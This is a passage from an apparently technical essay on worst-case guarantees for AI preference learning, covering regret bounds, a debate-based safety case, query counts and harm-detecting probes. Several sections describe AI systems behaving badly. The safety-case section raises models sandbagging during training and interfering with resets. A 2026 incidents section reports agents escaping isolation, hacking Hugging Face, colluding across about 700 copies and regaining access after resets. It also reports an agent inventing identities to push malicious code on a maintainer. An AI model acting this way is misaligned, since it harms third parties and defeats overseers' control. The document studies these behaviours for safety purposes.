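A developer whose deployment fails the test can change the deployment instead of the learning algorithm. The company could have the agent move files to an archive that only staff can empty. If having to undo a mistake then counts as 10 units of harm, mistakes on the ten dangerous tasks do at most 100 units of harm in total, compared with 10 million before. If nothing else the agent does can cause more than 10 units of harm, the general bound also falls to 100,000 units, or 10% of the total value. The company could also have the agent ask a mentor, a human on call during deployment, before it acts on an unfamiliar task.

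An agent that needs approval to delete files, pay suppliers or change alarm settings saves less work, and staff who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. The archive protects the records only if someone notices the mistake before emptying it.

Slower deployment and faster retraining both reduce k. If the company runs ten copies instead of a thousand, they make 14,400 decisions a day, and with hourly retraining they make only 600 before a correction. But slow deployment gives little information about rare tasks, because the ten copies would take about a week on average to encounter their first dangerous task. Fast retraining also helps only if someone notices mistakes quickly. If nobody notices a mistake for a month, k includes every decision made in that month.

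Where none of this is enough, there is a strong argument for a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't have to cover every kind of mistake. Accuracy on every task can be very hard to achieve, depending on the class of rules. A developer might require only that the system never do anything irreversible, and accept ordinary mistakes. The system could then refuse a hundred harmless deletions to avoid one disastrous one. Such a cautious rule may be much easier to learn than the exact boundary between good and bad deletions.

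An agent may have no safety margin in the work where people most want help. An agent that maintains a hospital's backups can't keep away from the only copy of a record, because looking after that copy is its job. In a large project, avoiding disaster can be part of nearly every step, so developers can't treat it as a separate and simpler task.

Under another proposal, developers would try to get worst-case assurance from average-case learning by training a second system to search for tasks on which the first would act disastrously. If each search misses an existing flaw 10% of the time, ten independent searches will all miss it only once in ten billion times. The searcher needs to perform well on average, and each failure wastes only one search. But this calculation assumes the searches fail independently. If the searcher can't recognise a particular flaw at all, repeating the search won't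 find it.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They focus on sabotage, such as faked experimental data or false claims in a paper.

The agent learns through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a model that simulates a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. Debate is meant to help with questions too hard for a person to judge unaided, because each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. The safety case makes four claims:

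1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. An error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The first two claims together give an average-case guarantee. The third depends on online training, the continuous retraining in Christiano's argument. Every action the agent takes goes through a debate, and the developers update the model every k steps, so the model faces the same pressure to be honest in deployment as in training.

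For the fourth claim, the deployment is designed to limit ρ. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, in which it might do one to two weeks of human work. It then sends out a document resembling a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses it only if the paper passes every debate.

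The authors can't tell where human feedback fails, so they assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it could. They argue that sabotage would take some number Z of bad actions within one run, and that an agent with error rate ε is very unlikely to take that many. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage is below one in a million if sabotage takes 30, but about 97% if it takes five. A low error rate is therefore reassuring only when Z is well above the expected number of errors.

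The assumption that errors are independent matters here too. An average error rate of 1% could also mean that every action is bad in one run out of a hundred. The chance of 30 bad actions in a run would then be 1%, more than 10,000 times higher than if errors were independent. The sketch allows for a probability distribution over the error rate, which could represent such a case, but someone would have to estimate how often whole runs go wrong.

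Imperfect feedback weakens the regret bound as well. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the bound for their setting could be

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's, and the second is the loss from errors that the debates don't catch. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, each term comes to 10,000 over a million decisions, or 1% of the total value. Over 100 million decisions, the first term's share falls to 0.1%, but the second's stays at 1%. More retraining on the same faulty judgements doesn't reduce the second term.

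Random errors by the judges should average out during training, so the paper's main concern is systematic errors, such as accepting claims that exploit a human bias. Christiano similarly argues that in low-stakes settings generally, if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, conditions can get worse through thousands of small steps, none of which looks alarming. A deployment can therefore pass the test on ρ and k and still go badly because people reward the wrong behaviour.

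Buhl and colleagues say that their argument isn't strong with current techniques. The first claim is one major gap, because a model might avoid certain winning strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. The limit on each run can also fail, since an agent might interfere with the reset or coordinate with later runs, or online training might make it capable of sabotage in fewer steps.

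In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims both fail. A single error may cause a disaster, and retraining would come too late to prevent it, so the developer would need separate evidence that the agent also behaves well outside training. The paper offers some hope of extending the argument. The system could generate many candidate actions and debate them before carrying any out. The most severe errors might also be the easiest for people to catch, leaving mostly minor ones.

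They expect that the low-stakes claim will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still think the argument is useful, because earlier and more limited systems might do the alignment research that the later ones need. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases more broadly, finding that it borrows the term from safety-critical industries but rarely uses safety cases as those industries do, to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Applying that practice to the debate sketch would mean updating the estimates of ρ, k and Z as the agent's capabilities and permissions change.

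### How much harm agents did in single runs in 2026

Two sets of incidents in July 2026 give some evidence about realistic values of ρ and k. In both, testers were measuring how well AI agents could hack and had switched off safeguards that released products have. Neither set was a failure of preference learning in the sense used here.

The first began in an OpenAI cybersecurity test, when agents escaped the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four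 private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

Correction took much longer. OpenAI received a relevant alert on 27 June, but its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, about eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. A developer who estimated k from retraining speed alone would have missed most of this delay.

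The incident also shows how far copies can depart from independent behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Together they achieved things that single agents could not have, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

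The effects also carried over from one run to the next. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the server that the agents used to exchange messages. This erased the messages, but within days the agents found another way to communicate through the server. On 19 July, agents running a different model recovered material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The debate-based safety case relies on resets to keep each run separate, and these events suggest that a reset has to remove everything an agent could have changed.

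AISI had its own incident later in the month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of Mythos 5 runs therefore included unsanctioned actions, compared with 8% of all runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so even the Mythos 5 rate is little help in estimating how much harm one run can do.

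In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. AISI also says that in several cases agents narrowly failed because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

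These cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary deployments. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and some of its agents wrongly believed that they could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incidents are more useful for estimating ρ. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents, so an estimate based on their official permissions would have put the possible harm to Hugging Face at zero.

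## Counting the queries needed for a guarantee on every task

The number of human answers needed for a worst-case guarantee depends on how much an answer about one task reveals about the others. Depending on what people want, the guarantee can take a couple of dozen answers or one for every task it covers. The number of candidate rules and the VC dimension largely determine how many answers an average-case guarantee needs, but they don't distinguish these two cases.

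### Two classes with the same average-case cost

Suppose the company's agent can face a million different tasks, and on each one people want it either to help or to refuse. Developers can ask about any task they choose, and people always answer correctly.

Suppose a million tasks are ordered by risk, and people want the agent to refuse every task above some level that the developers don't know. There are 1,000,001 candidate rules, one for each place where the line could fall. The developers first ask about the task in the middle. If people want help with it, they also want help with every safer task, and if they want it refused, they also want every riskier task refused. Each answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules, so 20 questions are enough to determine what people want on all million tasks.

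Now suppose people want help with every task except possibly one, and nothing indicates which. There are again 1,000,001 candidate rules, but an answer of "help" removes only one of them. After 999,999 such answers, the last task could still be the exception, so the worst case takes a million questions.

Both classes have a VC dimension of 1, because the risk line works like the earlier cut-off on question length and no rule in the single-exception class refuses two tasks. The basic PAC bound is also the same for both, at about 1,840 random labels for an average error of 1% with 99% confidence. The average-case guarantee is easy to meet in the single-exception class because an agent that always helps is wrong on at most one task.

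The figure of 20 questions also depends on the developers being able to choose which tasks to ask about. If they labelled random tasks instead, they could be sure where the line falls only after seeing the tasks immediately on either side of it. With a million equally likely tasks, that would take about 1.5 million draws on average.

### A measure of the worst-case cost

In active learning, an algorithm has a large supply of unlabelled cases and chooses which ones people should label. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) gives a general way to tell classes of rules that need few labels from those that need many, using a measure called the star number. Its definition starts with a reference rule and a list of tasks. For each task on the list, some other rule in the class must disagree with the reference on that task and agree with it on the rest of the list. The star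 number is the length of the longest possible list.

For the single exception, the reference can be "always help" and the list can contain all million tasks, so the star number is a million. For the risk line, the star number is 2, because moving the line far enough to change the answer on a distant task also changes the answers on the tasks in between, so the list can hold only one task on each side of the line.

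Without noise, achieving an average error of ε on every task distribution takes at least on the order of min(s, 1/ε) labels and at most on the order of s × log(1/ε), where s is the star number. When a million tasks are equally likely, an average error below one in a million means that every answer is right. By these formulas, that takes a few tens of labels for the risk line and about a million for the single exception.

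Many classes fall between these extremes. Suppose any exceptions form one unbroken run of at least 10,000 tasks in the order. Asking about every 10,000th task takes 100 questions and is certain to hit the run if there is one. Two binary searches of 14 questions each then locate its ends.

| What the developers know in advance | Random labels for 1% average error | Chosen questions to settle every task |
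|---|---|---|
| People want refusal above one risk level | about 1,840 | 20 |
| Any exceptions form one run of at least 10,000 tasks | about 3,150 | at most 128 |
| There is at most one exception, anywhere | about 1,840 | 1,000,000 |
| People want refusal above one risk level, with at most one exception | about 3,220 | about 1,000,000 |

The last row allows for one exception to the risk order. This less than doubles the number of questions needed for the average-case guarantee, but raises the number needed for the worst-case guarantee from 20 to about a million. The 20 answers can't show whether such an exception exists, so a developer who relies on them needs some other reason to believe there is none.

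Human error increases the number of queries needed. If people answer any question wrongly at most a fraction β of the time, the upper bound grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)², ignoring logarithms. The factor is 4 when β is 25% and 100 when β is 45%. People are probably least reliable on tasks close to the risk line, and most of the questions in a binary search are about those tasks.

### Preferences that depend on a few features

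Real tasks can rarely be ranked in a single order of risk. A richer assumption is that people value an outcome by a weighted sum of d features, such as the money it costs and the data it destroys. The system can observe the features but has to learn the weights.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) analyses a system that serves one person over a series of tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone values from how they act. Each task has its own known goal, and the person has hidden preferences that stay the same across tasks. For example, a reward for parking a self-driving car is easy to write down, but the car can park successfully while boxing in the cars next to it. The system has to learn that the person also cares about courtesy to other drivers.

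In the main version, the system doesn't choose its tasks, and an adversary may choose them. The system proposes a way to act. If the proposal is worse than the best option by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best option.

The learning algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every set of weights still consistent with the demonstrations. It acts as if the weights at the centre were correct. Each mistake shows that the true weights lie in one half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around that half. No mistake can eliminate weights very close to the true ones, so the shrinking has to stop. The total number of mistakes is at most

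2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

which is of order d² log(d/ε). If every weight lies between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 mistakes for ten features and 168,000 for a hundred.

The limit grows slowly as ε shrinks. With ten features, reducing ε from 0.01 to one in a million raises the limit from 1,570 to about 3,600. The same change would multiply the basic PAC bound by 10,000. The limit's slow growth would help the company, whose tolerance has to be tiny relative to its largest harm.

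Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Their adversary tests one weight at a time, always at a value where the algorithm can only guess. The algorithm gets about half of these tests wrong, and each round of tests only halves its uncertainty about the weights.

If the system can design the tasks, it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of how many states the world has. The system sets up a choice in every state between staying put and moving to a reference state of known value. It then adjusts the task's own reward to run a binary search on every state at once. For ε = 0.01, seven demonstrations are enough. But each must show the person's choice in every state, so with 1,000 states the seven demonstrations contain 7,000 choices.

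A limit on mistakes also does not guarantee that there will be none. In the single-exception class, an agent that always helps until someone corrects it makes at most one mistake, without anyone answering questions in advance. But that one mistake could destroy the hospital's records. The 1,570 mistakes in the linear case could include some on dangerous tasks, and they could come at any time, because the theorem allows tasks to arrive in any order. To avoid these mistakes in deployment, developers would have to provoke them beforehand, for example in simulated tasks.

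They would also need tasks in which the relevant features vary. When the environment is fixed and the system can change only the task's reward, the error in the learned weights can grow as the available actions become more alike. For example, if every training task includes a backup, no number of demonstrations can reveal the weight people place on destroying the only copy of something.

The query count also depends on the assumption that demonstrations are complete. If the person shows only one sequence of actions after each mistake, the demonstrations are partly random, so the algorithm has to collect a batch of mistakes before each update. With ten states and both ε and δ at 0.01, the formula gives a batch size of about 4,000 mistakes.

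### Ranking from comparisons

The 20 questions in the first example are enough only once the tasks have been sorted by risk, either by someone's judgment or using some reliable measure. If people had to sort a million tasks by comparing pairs, even perfect judges would need about 18.5 million comparisons, because each answer supplies at most one bit and there are about 2^18,500,000 possible orders.

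People's comparisons are noisy, so the number needed also depends on the model of how they choose. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims that a small error in that model can greatly increase this number. When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, ranking n items takes on the order of n log n/Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the smallest gap between two items' scores. If the choice probabilities depart from the model by any γ > 0, then according to the thesis the number becomes of order n²/γ², up to a logarithmic factor.

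The argument concerns two adjacent items in the ranking. Under the exact model, comparisons with other items help order the two, because all comparisons depend on the same scores. An adversary who controls part of each choice probability can cancel this indirect evidence, so that only comparisons involving at least one of the two items help. These make up about 4/n of all pairs, or 0.8% when n is 500.

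The result assumes that developers compare random pairs and that the departures from the model are as unhelpful as possible. Guo notes that choosing which pairs to compare can restore growth of order n log n. The jump is also in how the number of comparisons grows with n, so it may not appear at practical sizes. With 500 items, Δ = 0.008 and γ = 0.08, all values from the thesis's examples, the formulas give 49 million comparisons for the exact model and 39 million for the wrong model, ignoring constants.

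The dependence on γ is hard to accept as a worst-case rate, because the formula implies that ranking takes fewer queries when choices depart further from the model. An adversary who controls 8% of each choice probability can imitate one who controls only 1%, so the worst case can't get easier as γ grows.

Developers who can choose their comparisons may not need the Bradley–Terry model. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) ranks each item by its probability of beating a random opponent, without assuming a formula for the choice probabilities. Its algorithm compares every unplaced item with random opponents and stops testing an item once its win rate is clearly high or low enough to place it. The paper proves that when every comparison could realistically go either way, assuming Bradley–Terry or a similar model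 reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The savings can be large if people almost always agree on which item is better.

Close scores and poor links between items also make learning harder. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the share of pairs that a learned reward puts in the right order. For any gap k, the bound is the share of pairs whose true scores differ by at least k, minus a term proportional to 1/(k²λ), where λ measures how well the comparisons connect the items. This term shrinks with more data, but if the comparisons barely connect two groups of items, it can be so large that the bound is useless. Even when the bound is high, it is only an average over pairs.

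### How much communication agreement requires

These counts concern what one system learns about one set of preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on many objectives, using the example of a person called Alice and a robot called Rob. A task can be in any of D states, and Alice and Rob start with different beliefs about how likely each state is. An objective gives each state a value between 0 and 1. Alice and Rob take turns sending messages, such as their current estimate of the objective's expected value, and rule out states that don't fit the messages they have received. They agree once their estimates differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

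The general version has M objectives and N agents, and every pair of agents must agree on every objective. Nayebi proves several lower bounds for it:

- Some objectives and starting beliefs require at least of order MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication. This holds for every protocol, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.
- For a narrower type of protocol, the minimum rises to order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. In these protocols, agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs, and each bit sent can change the evidence only by a limited factor.
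- Agents that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling may need of order 1/ν samples, as described earlier. This is the "needle" result, because the difference between their beliefs can depend on a very rare state. In the most extreme case, ν is of order e^(−D), and the number of samples is exponential in D.

The first bound is small for most practical numbers of objectives. With one person, one AI system, 100 objectives and ε = 1%, it is about 2,700 bits, or 330 bytes, ignoring the constant. With a million objectives, it is about 3 megabytes. The bound becomes prohibitive when people's values require a separate objective for almost every situation, because even 100 yes-or-no features can describe about 10^30 situations.

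The claim that "all human values" are intractable to encode therefore depends on how much those values have in common across situations, which the theorem doesn't establish. The factor N² comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, but in practice agreement between two AI systems may matter much less than agreement between each system and the people it serves.

In the second bound, the effect of D depends on the starting beliefs. For one objective, two agents and a million states, the bound is about 2 million bits when ν is 0.5 and about 4,000 bits when ν is 0.001. When the starting beliefs are identical, an earlier result that Nayebi cites gives a protocol in which the number of messages doesn't depend on D. An AI system that already shares most of people's beliefs about a task may therefore need far less communication than one that starts without them.

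### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Nayebi's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" rests mainly on the needle result, which concerns a case built to be hard. The single-exception class also has a hard worst case, but that doesn't mean the risk line requires many queries. To apply the needle result to a particular system, someone would have to show that its rare states are as unrelated to common ones as the proof requires.

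The bounds also measure communication or sampling between agents, so they don't give the number of human labels that a neural network needs. A network can learn about human values from text before anyone gives it feedback. That information still counts towards the total number of bits, but it can be far easier to obtain than human answers. A developer who can describe a dangerous state can also ask about it without waiting for a random sample to produce it.

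Some of the needles are so rare that a deployed system would never encounter them by chance. With 100 states, e^(−D) is about 4 × 10^(−44). But rarity is less reassuring when a system searches for high scores, like the earlier example that keeps the best of 10,000 responses. This is the best reason to take the needle result seriously, although it leaves open whether the reward is wrong in those states and whether the system can reach them.

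Satisfying the agreement criterion also doesn't rule out reward hacking. With δ at 1%, Alice and Rob can satisfy it while disagreeing on all of the company's dangerous tasks, because those make up much less than 1% of the total. They could also agree on a value that is wrong. Disagreement doesn't always lead to reward hacking either, because a system that knows it disagrees with people about a rare state can refuse to act there.

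Nayebi also gives an example with two agents that have limited computing power. Even when the agents share a starting belief and the tolerances are very loose, the formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. But the formula is an upper bound for a particular protocol. It shows that this protocol eventually finishes, and a better one might be much faster.

### Guaranteeing fewer objectives

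Because the general bound is proportional to M, Nayebi recommends guaranteeing a small set of objectives that people can agree on. The company could use average-case training for its many preferences about how the agent writes and plans, and reserve the stronger guarantee for a few requirements.

Nayebi's follow-up work applies this idea to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. It gives the system five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch working, be truthful, avoid irreversible effects, and do the assigned task. No amount of success on the task can make up for a loss on a higher objective. An agent that followed this order would keep the hospital's records without being taught about hospitals specifically, because deleting the only copy is irreversible.

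One objection is that a strict order can leave the lower objectives with no influence. Almost any action might slightly change the probability that people can still switch the system off later. A system that follows the order strictly would then spend all its effort on tiny differences in the first objective and never work on the task.

Nayebi replies that the safety objectives apply only to the next step. The system checks, for example, whether a person has approved an action and whether it can be undone. It doesn't try to maximise approval or reversibility over the long run. This answers the objection for a system that works this way, but developers still have to build one and make sure it correctly identifies irreversible actions, including rare ones.

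Even a short list of objectives can take many questions to learn. The single-exception class involves one person, one system and one objective, yet it can take a million questions. A thousand separate objectives that each have a risk line over the million tasks would take only 20,000. The company should therefore prefer objectives with simple rules, as well as a short list. "Never delete a file unless a copy exists" is a good candidate, because the agent can check for a copy before it acts. "Never do anything a hospital would regret" is also a single objective, but it could have any number of unrelated exceptions.

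### How much structure pretraining supplies

Developers don't have to write down every connection between tasks. A reward model usually starts from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, which may connect tasks in ways that let judgements about one kind of task also settle another. Researchers can look for such connections by testing reward models on kinds of task absent from their preference data. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

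*RM-OPD* (2026) describes a method that trains specialist reward models in three domains and combines their abilities in one model. On a set of chat tasks outside those domains, the base model scored 59.43%, where random guessing would score 50%. Training on a mixture of the three domains reduced the score to 58.14%, while the combined model scored 60.98%, about 1.5 points above the base model. Most of the combined model's ability on these tasks was therefore already in the base model.

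Changing the test can reverse the ranking of the two methods. The combined model beat the mixed one by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but scored 64.96% against the mixed model's 67.72% at comparing two pieces at a time. A single benchmark of unseen tasks is therefore a poor basis for deciding which reward model generalises better.

Some reward models do well with little preference data. *OpenReward* (2025) trained one on 27,000 examples to judge long answers that require a lot of knowledge. It reports that this model substantially outperformed the reward models RM-R1 and JudgeLRM-7B on benchmarks unlike its training data, and partly attributes the gain to the model's ability to look up outside evidence. If so, documents the model could consult while judging provided some of the structure that human comparisons would otherwise have had to supply.

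*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that small changes can still cause large losses in accuracy. In one experiment, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar prompts and responses to 65.69% when researchers replaced some of the words in the responses with random ones. In another, reward models trained implicitly, through direct preference optimisation, lost up to 7% in accuracy on responses from a different language model.

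The survey's evidence on mathematics is more encouraging. Reward models that judge the steps of a solution become less accurate when they move from easier problems to competition-level ones, but judgements learned on easy problems can still help with hard ones. Using these judgements to weight the votes among a model's candidate answers improved results by 8–10% over a simple majority vote. Training a model with rewards learned from easier tasks gave 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for imitation training on the full dataset. Easy and hard problems share rules of reasoning, so here answers about one kind of task do carry over to another.

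None of these figures measures accuracy on rare dangerous tasks, and a high average on an unseen kind of task wouldn't show how many questions a guarantee needs. Suppose a reward model is right on 99% of the pairs from a new kind of task. If its mistakes follow no pattern, people have to check every pair to find them all. If the mistakes have a common cause, such as ignoring whether a backup exists, a few judgements might correct them all. A developer can get some evidence about which case applies by training on ten judgements of the new kind, then on a hundred, and measuring how much accuracy improves on pairs left out of training.

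## Directing human questions toward rare dangerous tasks

When a company draws tasks at random, nearly all of its human answers go to tasks that could do little harm. It can instead choose which tasks people see. It can use a program that needs little compute to flag suspicious tasks for review, sample tasks in proportion to the harm they could do, ask people about tasks where the model is uncertain, make up dangerous tasks, or pay people to look for failures. These methods change how often people see dangerous tasks, but they don't by themselves improve how well people judge them.

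### What a perfect flag saves

A flag is a quick test that marks tasks likely to be dangerous before a person looks at them. To see how much a flag helps, suppose one task in 1,000 is of a dangerous kind, which is a hundred times more common than in the company's case. People want either response A on all such tasks or response B on all of them, and their judgements on other tasks don't show which. People answer correctly 60% of the time. A developer who settles on the wrong response loses γ per task, averaged over all tasks, and wants to reduce that expected loss to γ/100.

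Gaikwad's lower bound on the expected loss after n random tasks was (γ/4) × exp(−npκ). If people are right with probability 0.5 + ε, then

κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε),

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.0811. Setting the bound equal to γ/100 gives n = ln 25/(0.001 × 0.0811), or about 39,700. No learner can reach the target with fewer random tasks.

If a flag identifies dangerous tasks perfectly, a developer can screen tasks with it, ask a person about each flagged task, and follow the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of T answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²), which falls to 1% at about 230 answers when ε = 0.1. Finding that many dangerous tasks requires screening about 230,000, but people only have to read the flagged ones.

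The developer often needs fewer answers. An exact binomial calculation gives about 130 instead of 230. Gaikwad also suggests a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Here the developer could stop when one response leads by 12 votes, which takes about 59 answers on average.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, estimates that one human comparison takes ten seconds to five minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 230 answers would cost $23 to $161, while judging all 230,000 tasks would cost $23,000 to $161,000. Tasks that need a pharmacist or a systems administrator would cost more.

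### Two weaknesses in the published bounds

In Gaikwad's theorem for the perfect flag, every screened task counts as a query, so the total here is 230,000, almost six times the lower bound of 39,700 for a learner without a flag. The figure of 230 answers counts something different from that bound, so comparing the two doesn't show that the flag reduces the requirement.

The lower bound also counts tasks. Its proof allows the learner to look at each task before deciding whether to ask about it, and bounds only the number of dangerous tasks in n draws. About 40 of 39,700 tasks are dangerous, so the bound shows only that a learner that can recognise them needs at least about 40 answers. A fair comparison uses the majority vote both with and without the flag. Without the flag, people have to judge about 230,000 tasks to produce 230 useful answers, so the perfect flag reduces human work by a factor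 of 1/p, or 1,000.

The other weakness is more serious. The September 2025 version of the working paper sets the probability that an answer favours the truly better response at 0.5 + ε in one world and 0.5 − ε in the other. Suppose ε = 0.1 and A is better in the first world, so people choose A 60% of the time. In the second world B is better, but people choose B only 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. Because the answers follow the same pattern in both worlds, no number of queries can reveal which world is the real one.

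The formula for κ fits a different case, in which people choose A 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other, so they are right 60% of the time in both. The calculation therefore holds for noisy but honest answers, not for systematically biased ones.

A flag can make systematic bias worse. If people are right only 40% of the time on dangerous tasks, a majority of 230 answers is wrong about 99.9% of the time, and the developer will be confident in it. If people are right slightly more than half the time, a majority can still be reliable, but it takes many more answers. By the same formula, the developer needs about 23,000 answers if people are right 51% of the time, 920 if they are right 55% of the time, 230 at 60%, and only 15 at 90%. An answer from an expert who is right 90% of the time is therefore worth about 15 times the price of an answer from someone who is right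 60% of the time.

### Flags that miss dangerous tasks

Real flags miss some dangerous tasks and mark some harmless ones. Let c be the share of dangerous tasks that the flag catches and f the share of harmless tasks that it marks by mistake. To find T dangerous tasks, the flag must screen T/(pc) tasks, and people must look at

T × (1 + (1 − p)f/(pc))

of them. Gaikwad's theorem for imperfect flags gives only T/(pc), which is the right number of tasks to screen but says nothing about how many people must read. Its proof also assumes that the share of marked tasks that are truly dangerous can't exceed c. A flag that catches half the dangerous tasks and never gives a false alarm is a counterexample, since everything it marks is dangerous.

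*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic values of c and f. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activity while the model processes a text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could do significant harm. Because the model computes those activations anyway, a probe needs only about a millionth of the computation that a separate language model would need as a monitor. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

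With these rates, a kind that makes up one task in 1,000 would require the following amounts of work for 230 useful answers:

| Flag | Dangerous tasks caught | False alarms | Tasks screened | Tasks people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 230,000 |
| Activation probe | 43% | 1% | 535,000 | 5,600 |
| Best language-model monitor | 55% | 1% | 418,000 | 4,400 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 230,000 | 230 |

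When dangerous tasks are rare, flagging makes them about c/f times more common among the tasks people read, or 43 times for the probe. The company needed 37 answers at 75% accuracy about tasks that occur once in 100,000. To get them, its staff would read about 86,000 tasks flagged by the probe instead of 3.7 million random ones.

The probe might do worse in practice. McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with ambiguous stakes before testing, and a company can't remove those from its traffic. Their two-stage system also sends conversations with probe scores near the median to a second monitor that uses more compute. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median was roughly the boundary between high and low stakes. If only one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, almost all of those near the median are low-stakes, and a company would do better to send the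 ones with the highest scores.

A bigger problem is a flag that misses an entire kind of task. If a flag with a 43% catch rate catches 43% of every kind, screening more tasks makes up for the misses. But the same rate could mean that the flag catches every deletion of records and no payments to the wrong supplier. Screening more tasks then produces more deletions and still no payments, and the flagged data doesn't show that payments are missing.

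Slightly more human review than the minimum helps catch scattered errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested a system in which an AI model labels data, a critic model flags suspicious labels, and people correct them. People had enough time to correct every wrong label if the critic had found them all. The critic missed some, so the models trained on the data fell short on all six datasets. A further 10% of human effort nearly closed the gap on four of them. Extra review works if the critic ranks the remaining errors just below its cut-off. If the critic confidently rates a whole kind of dangerous task as safe, the company has to use part of its budget to check unflagged tasks chosen at random.

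### Sampling in proportion to the stakes

If a company has a rough estimate of how much harm each task could do, rather than just a yes-or-no flag, it can draw each task with a probability proportional to its frequency times its estimated harm. To recover the average over ordinary traffic, it multiplies each result by an importance weight, which is the task's ordinary probability divided by its probability of being drawn.

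In the running example, dangerous tasks account for about 10 of the 11 units of frequency times harm, so they would make up the same share of the sample, or about 45,000 of the 50,000 queries. Each dangerous task has a weight of 0.000011 and a harm of 1,000,000, while each ordinary task has a weight of 11 and a harm of 1. Weight times harm is 11 in both cases, so every answer counts equally toward the estimate of expected harm.

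But the company would need about 4.5 billion tasks to find 45,000 different dangerous ones, and its agent will encounter only about ten. It would do better to ask 37 questions about each of those ten and use the rest of the budget elsewhere.

Sampling by stakes depends heavily on the estimates of harm. If a dangerous task looks ordinary and the company estimates its harm at 1, the company draws it one-eleventh as often as under ordinary random sampling. If the company does draw the task and the agent fails on it, the weighted loss is 11 million, which outweighs everything else in the loss estimate. Drawing half the sample by ordinary random sampling limits both problems, because no task then appears less than half as often as under ordinary sampling, and no weight exceeds 2.

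### Bandit learning with catastrophes

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model that makes the value of a good guess about the stakes precise. *Online Learning 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets it out as a bandit problem, in which a learner tries several options (called arms) to find the best one. Here the arms are K different policies for acting on tasks. On each task, a policy earns a reward of at most b and carries some risk of catastrophe, and its net payoff is

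reward − risk/τ,

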